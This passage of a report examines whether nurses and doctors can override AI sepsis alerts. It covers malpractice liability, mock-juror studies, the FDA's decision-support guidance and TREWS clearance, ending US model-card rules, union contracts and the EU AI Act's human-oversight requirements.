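Under American malpractice law, clinicians are generally liable if they fail to act as a reasonably careful colleague would have and that failure causes harm. An alert does not change that test. If Hart had given the fluid and the woman's lungs had filled, following the alert would have been a weak defence, because a careful nurse would have noticed the catheter. If he had refused and she had died of sepsis, her family's lawyer would have had as evidence a time-stamped warning and an instruction he had disobeyed.

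In a 2019 *JAMA* article, the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that current law encourages doctors to provide standard care whatever an AI recommends. A doctor who departs from standard care on an AI's advice risks liability if the patient is harmed, but is fairly safe keeping to it, even if the AI's recommendation was better. Sepsis alerts usually agree with the hospital's protocol, so a clinician who declines one may seem to be rejecting standard care, even though treatment guidelines suggest holding off on antibiotics when infection is unlikely and the patient is not in shock.

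Experiments with mock jurors suggest that accepting or rejecting an AI's advice can affect how a doctor is judged. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended something unusual, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar benefit.

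Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told more than 1,300 people about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, nearly three-quarters sided with the patient if an AI had spotted the bleed, compared with a little over half if the radiologist had used no AI. If the AI had missed it too, the share siding with the patient was not significantly lower than with no AI. Disagreeing with a correct warning may therefore increase a clinician's legal risk, while making the same mistake as the AI may do little to reduce it.

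These participants read short descriptions, heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate as a jury would, so the percentages are a poor guide to real verdicts. Sepsis also differs from radiology because a jury can look at the same scan years later, but nobody can re-examine a patient as he was at 2:15 pm. The clinician's written reason for an override therefore matters more in sepsis cases.

The alert's error rate also matters. At Michigan, nearly nine in ten patients flagged by either version of Epic's model did not have sepsis, so a defence lawyer could argue that a careful nurse had good reason to doubt any single alert. Bernstein's team found that telling participants the AI's error rate could make them more lenient. But a hospital can offer that defence only if it has measured the rate.

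For a nurse, discipline at work may be a more immediate worry than a lawsuit, because employers are usually liable for their staff's negligence. The law may also change. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services asked for comments on how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care, including on liability, according to Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark A Strategic Pivot In Federal Health IT Policy*.

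### What current rules give the clinician

A formal right to override an alert is of little use to a clinician who has no information about it or no time to check the patient. She also needs colleagues to take her objection seriously. The table compares the main rules and agreements as of December 2026.

| Rule or agreement | Right to override | Time to check | Information | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
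| US guidance on decision-support software | No | No, but lack of time is a reason to regulate an alert | Recommended for exempt software | No |
| US clearance of TREWS | Implied, since the flag must not be the sole basis for a decision | No | Factors behind each flag | No |
| US disclosure rule for certified records | No | No | About the model, until 28 December 2026 | No |
| Joint Commission guidance | No | No | Through training and monitoring, if hospitals choose | No |
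| Union contract at UC Davis | No | No | A chance to ask questions | A discussion before launch |
| EU AI Act | Yes, once the deferred duties apply | Not stated | Yes | Yes, for the people assigned to oversee the system |

### The FDA's test for decision-support software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and these can include software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision-support software that meets all four of these criteria:

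1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from tests or sensors, or patterns such as continuous readings.
2. It displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as a single laboratory result.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

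FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria for exempting software from regulation as a device. Software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and raises an alarm counts as a device. It fails the third or fourth criterion because it gives a specific diagnosis or directive and supports an urgent decision. Software that looks for deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings is also a device. Warnings about drug interactions and allergies can be exempt, so the alerts that doctors override most often are largely outside the FDA's control.

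The FDA reasons that a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It also says that urgency increases automation bias, and warns of errors of both commission and omission. It cites only one paper for the claim about urgency, an engineering conference paper from 2004, so the direct evidence is thin, though the argument is plausible.

The 2022 version of the guidance excluded time-critical software under the third criterion. The FDA dropped that wording in a revision on 6 January 2026, but Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains that the agency moved the exclusion to the fourth criterion and that several of the FDA's examples still treat urgent predictions as devices. Some readers wrongly concluded from the deletion that urgent alerts had become exempt. On 29 January the agency issued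 a corrected version that removed leftover references to time-critical decisions from the third criterion.

The FDA's revised guidance on clinical decision support software loosened one rule, so the agency will not enforce the device requirements if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This can cover a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but not one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

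The guidance sets out which software the FDA oversees, but not what a hospital should do when a nurse disagrees with an alert. A hospital could order staff to follow alerts even from fully regulated software. The guidance is not binding, although the law it is based on is.

Few sepsis alerts seem to have gone through FDA review. Innolitics' *Software Device To Aid In The Prediction Or Diagnosis Of Sepsis* lists only two products in the FDA's class for sepsis prediction software, and neither is Epic's. Bayesian Health (2026), which sells TREWS, says that continuous sepsis monitors have historically been outside FDA oversight. The company has a commercial interest in drawing that contrast with its competitors, but the short list supports its claim.

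### The clearance of TREWS

The FDA cleared TREWS on 30 April under the name Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device (FDA, 2026). The company used the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It compared TREWS with Sepsis ImmunoScore, the other product in the class.

ImmunoScore uses up to 22 measurements to give a single assessment after a clinician has suspected sepsis and ordered a blood culture. TREWS monitors every adult in the emergency department or hospital, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. It uses 115 items from the record and makes a new prediction within an hour of new data arriving. Clinicians choose to order ImmunoScore, but TREWS can interrupt them while they are thinking about something else, so the problems of repeated and unwanted alerts apply mainly to TREWS.

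Bayesian Health calls TREWS the first cleared product to flag sepsis before clinicians suspect it. But its inputs include medications, procedures and requests for a specialist's opinion, which can reflect a clinician's existing suspicion. Epic's first model relied partly on such clues. TREWS may do much better, but not requiring a clinician's suspicion doesn't show that it works before anyone suspects sepsis.

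The approved use gives clinicians some support for overriding the flag, which "should not be used as the sole basis" for deciding that a patient has sepsis or will soon develop it. Staff must combine it with their own assessment and other test results. The application shows a summary of factors that may have contributed to each flag. Molander, an emergency doctor, told Scientific American that TREWS lets clinicians do other work before they acknowledge an alert, so they can look at the patient's record first.

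The FDA's summary also lists groups in which nobody has validated the device: children, patients in labour or maternity units, patients who had surgery in the past 90 minutes, and trauma patients who are not yet stable. A midwife who doubted a flag could point to this list if she knew about it. The list would not cover the man in the earlier example, who was two days past his bowel operation.

Under its guidance, the FDA regulates urgent alerts partly because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review them independently, yet this label relies on clinicians to weigh the flag against other evidence. Only the hospital can give them time to do this, through its staffing and its protocol. A protocol that started fluids as soon as the flag appeared would be hard to reconcile with the label, and a nurse in Hart's position could reasonably say so.

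### Disclosure rules that end in December 2026

A separate federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies record systems. Certified systems support care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. The HTI-1 rule required makers of these systems to disclose details of the predictive tools they supplied, in what became known as model cards, to help users judge whether a tool was fair, valid, effective and safe. Makers had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*.

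The duty lasted almost exactly two years. In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove it as part of a wider deregulation. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged. ONC gave way on many of its other proposals, removing 14 certification criteria instead of the planned 34. But Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that the final rule, published in October, drops the disclosure requirements for predictive tools and the duty to manage their risks. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, with some provisions following on 1 January.

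Nurses at the bedside probably lose little without model cards. A card might tell a nurse which patients the developer trained the model on, but not why the software flagged a particular patient, and few nurses would open one before phoning a doctor at night. The people who choose and test models lose more, especially at hospitals that can't afford much testing of their own, which were already the least likely to know how often their alerts were wrong.

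Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) advises developers to check their remaining obligations under customer contracts, FDA requirements and anti-discrimination laws. A large health system can probably insist on disclosure when it signs with a vendor, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power.

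### Voluntary guidance, state laws and union contracts

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. Its recommendations include setting up governance, monitoring the quality of AI tools, training staff and reporting safety problems confidentially. Monitoring could supply the local error rates that clinicians need, and confidential reporting gives nurses a way to raise complaints like Hart's. But the guidance is voluntary, and its main elements do not include a right to override alerts.

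State laws protect clinical judgement mostly in situations that don't involve hospital alerts, or by adding to clinicians' duties. A California law passed in 2024 prevents health insurers from leaving decisions about medical necessity to an algorithm alone, but it doesn't help a nurse whose own hospital tells her to follow an alert. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates, but doesn't give them more time to do it.

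Union contracts can give nurses a say before a hospital introduces a tool. Beebe, who is also a union representative, used her contract to request a formal discussion before UC Davis introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked patients' vital signs. According to Scientific American, nurses wanted to know how it would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to its alerts. Beebe says managers had few clear answers, and she felt people saw her and other nurses as resistant to technology when they raised questions.

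The hospital went ahead with a pilot and dropped the device after about a year. Beebe says nurses noticed the sickest patients' decline much sooner than the sensor did. UC Davis says only that the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitoring. The contract gave the nurses a right to be heard but no veto, and they still had to deal with the alerts for that year.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

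Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal right to override. It requires companies that supply high-risk AI to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and decide in any situation to disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

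These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment deferred them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. A sepsis alert for hospital wards would probably fall under the later date.

"Authority" matters most to someone in Beebe's position, because a nurse who needs a doctor's approval to decline an alert does not really have it. But Article 26 covers only the people the hospital assigns to oversee the system. A hospital could assign that role to a senior doctor or an informatics team and leave the bedside nurse with the same rules as before. The Act also does not mention time to check an alert, though the "support" hospitals must provide could be read to include enough staff on the ward.
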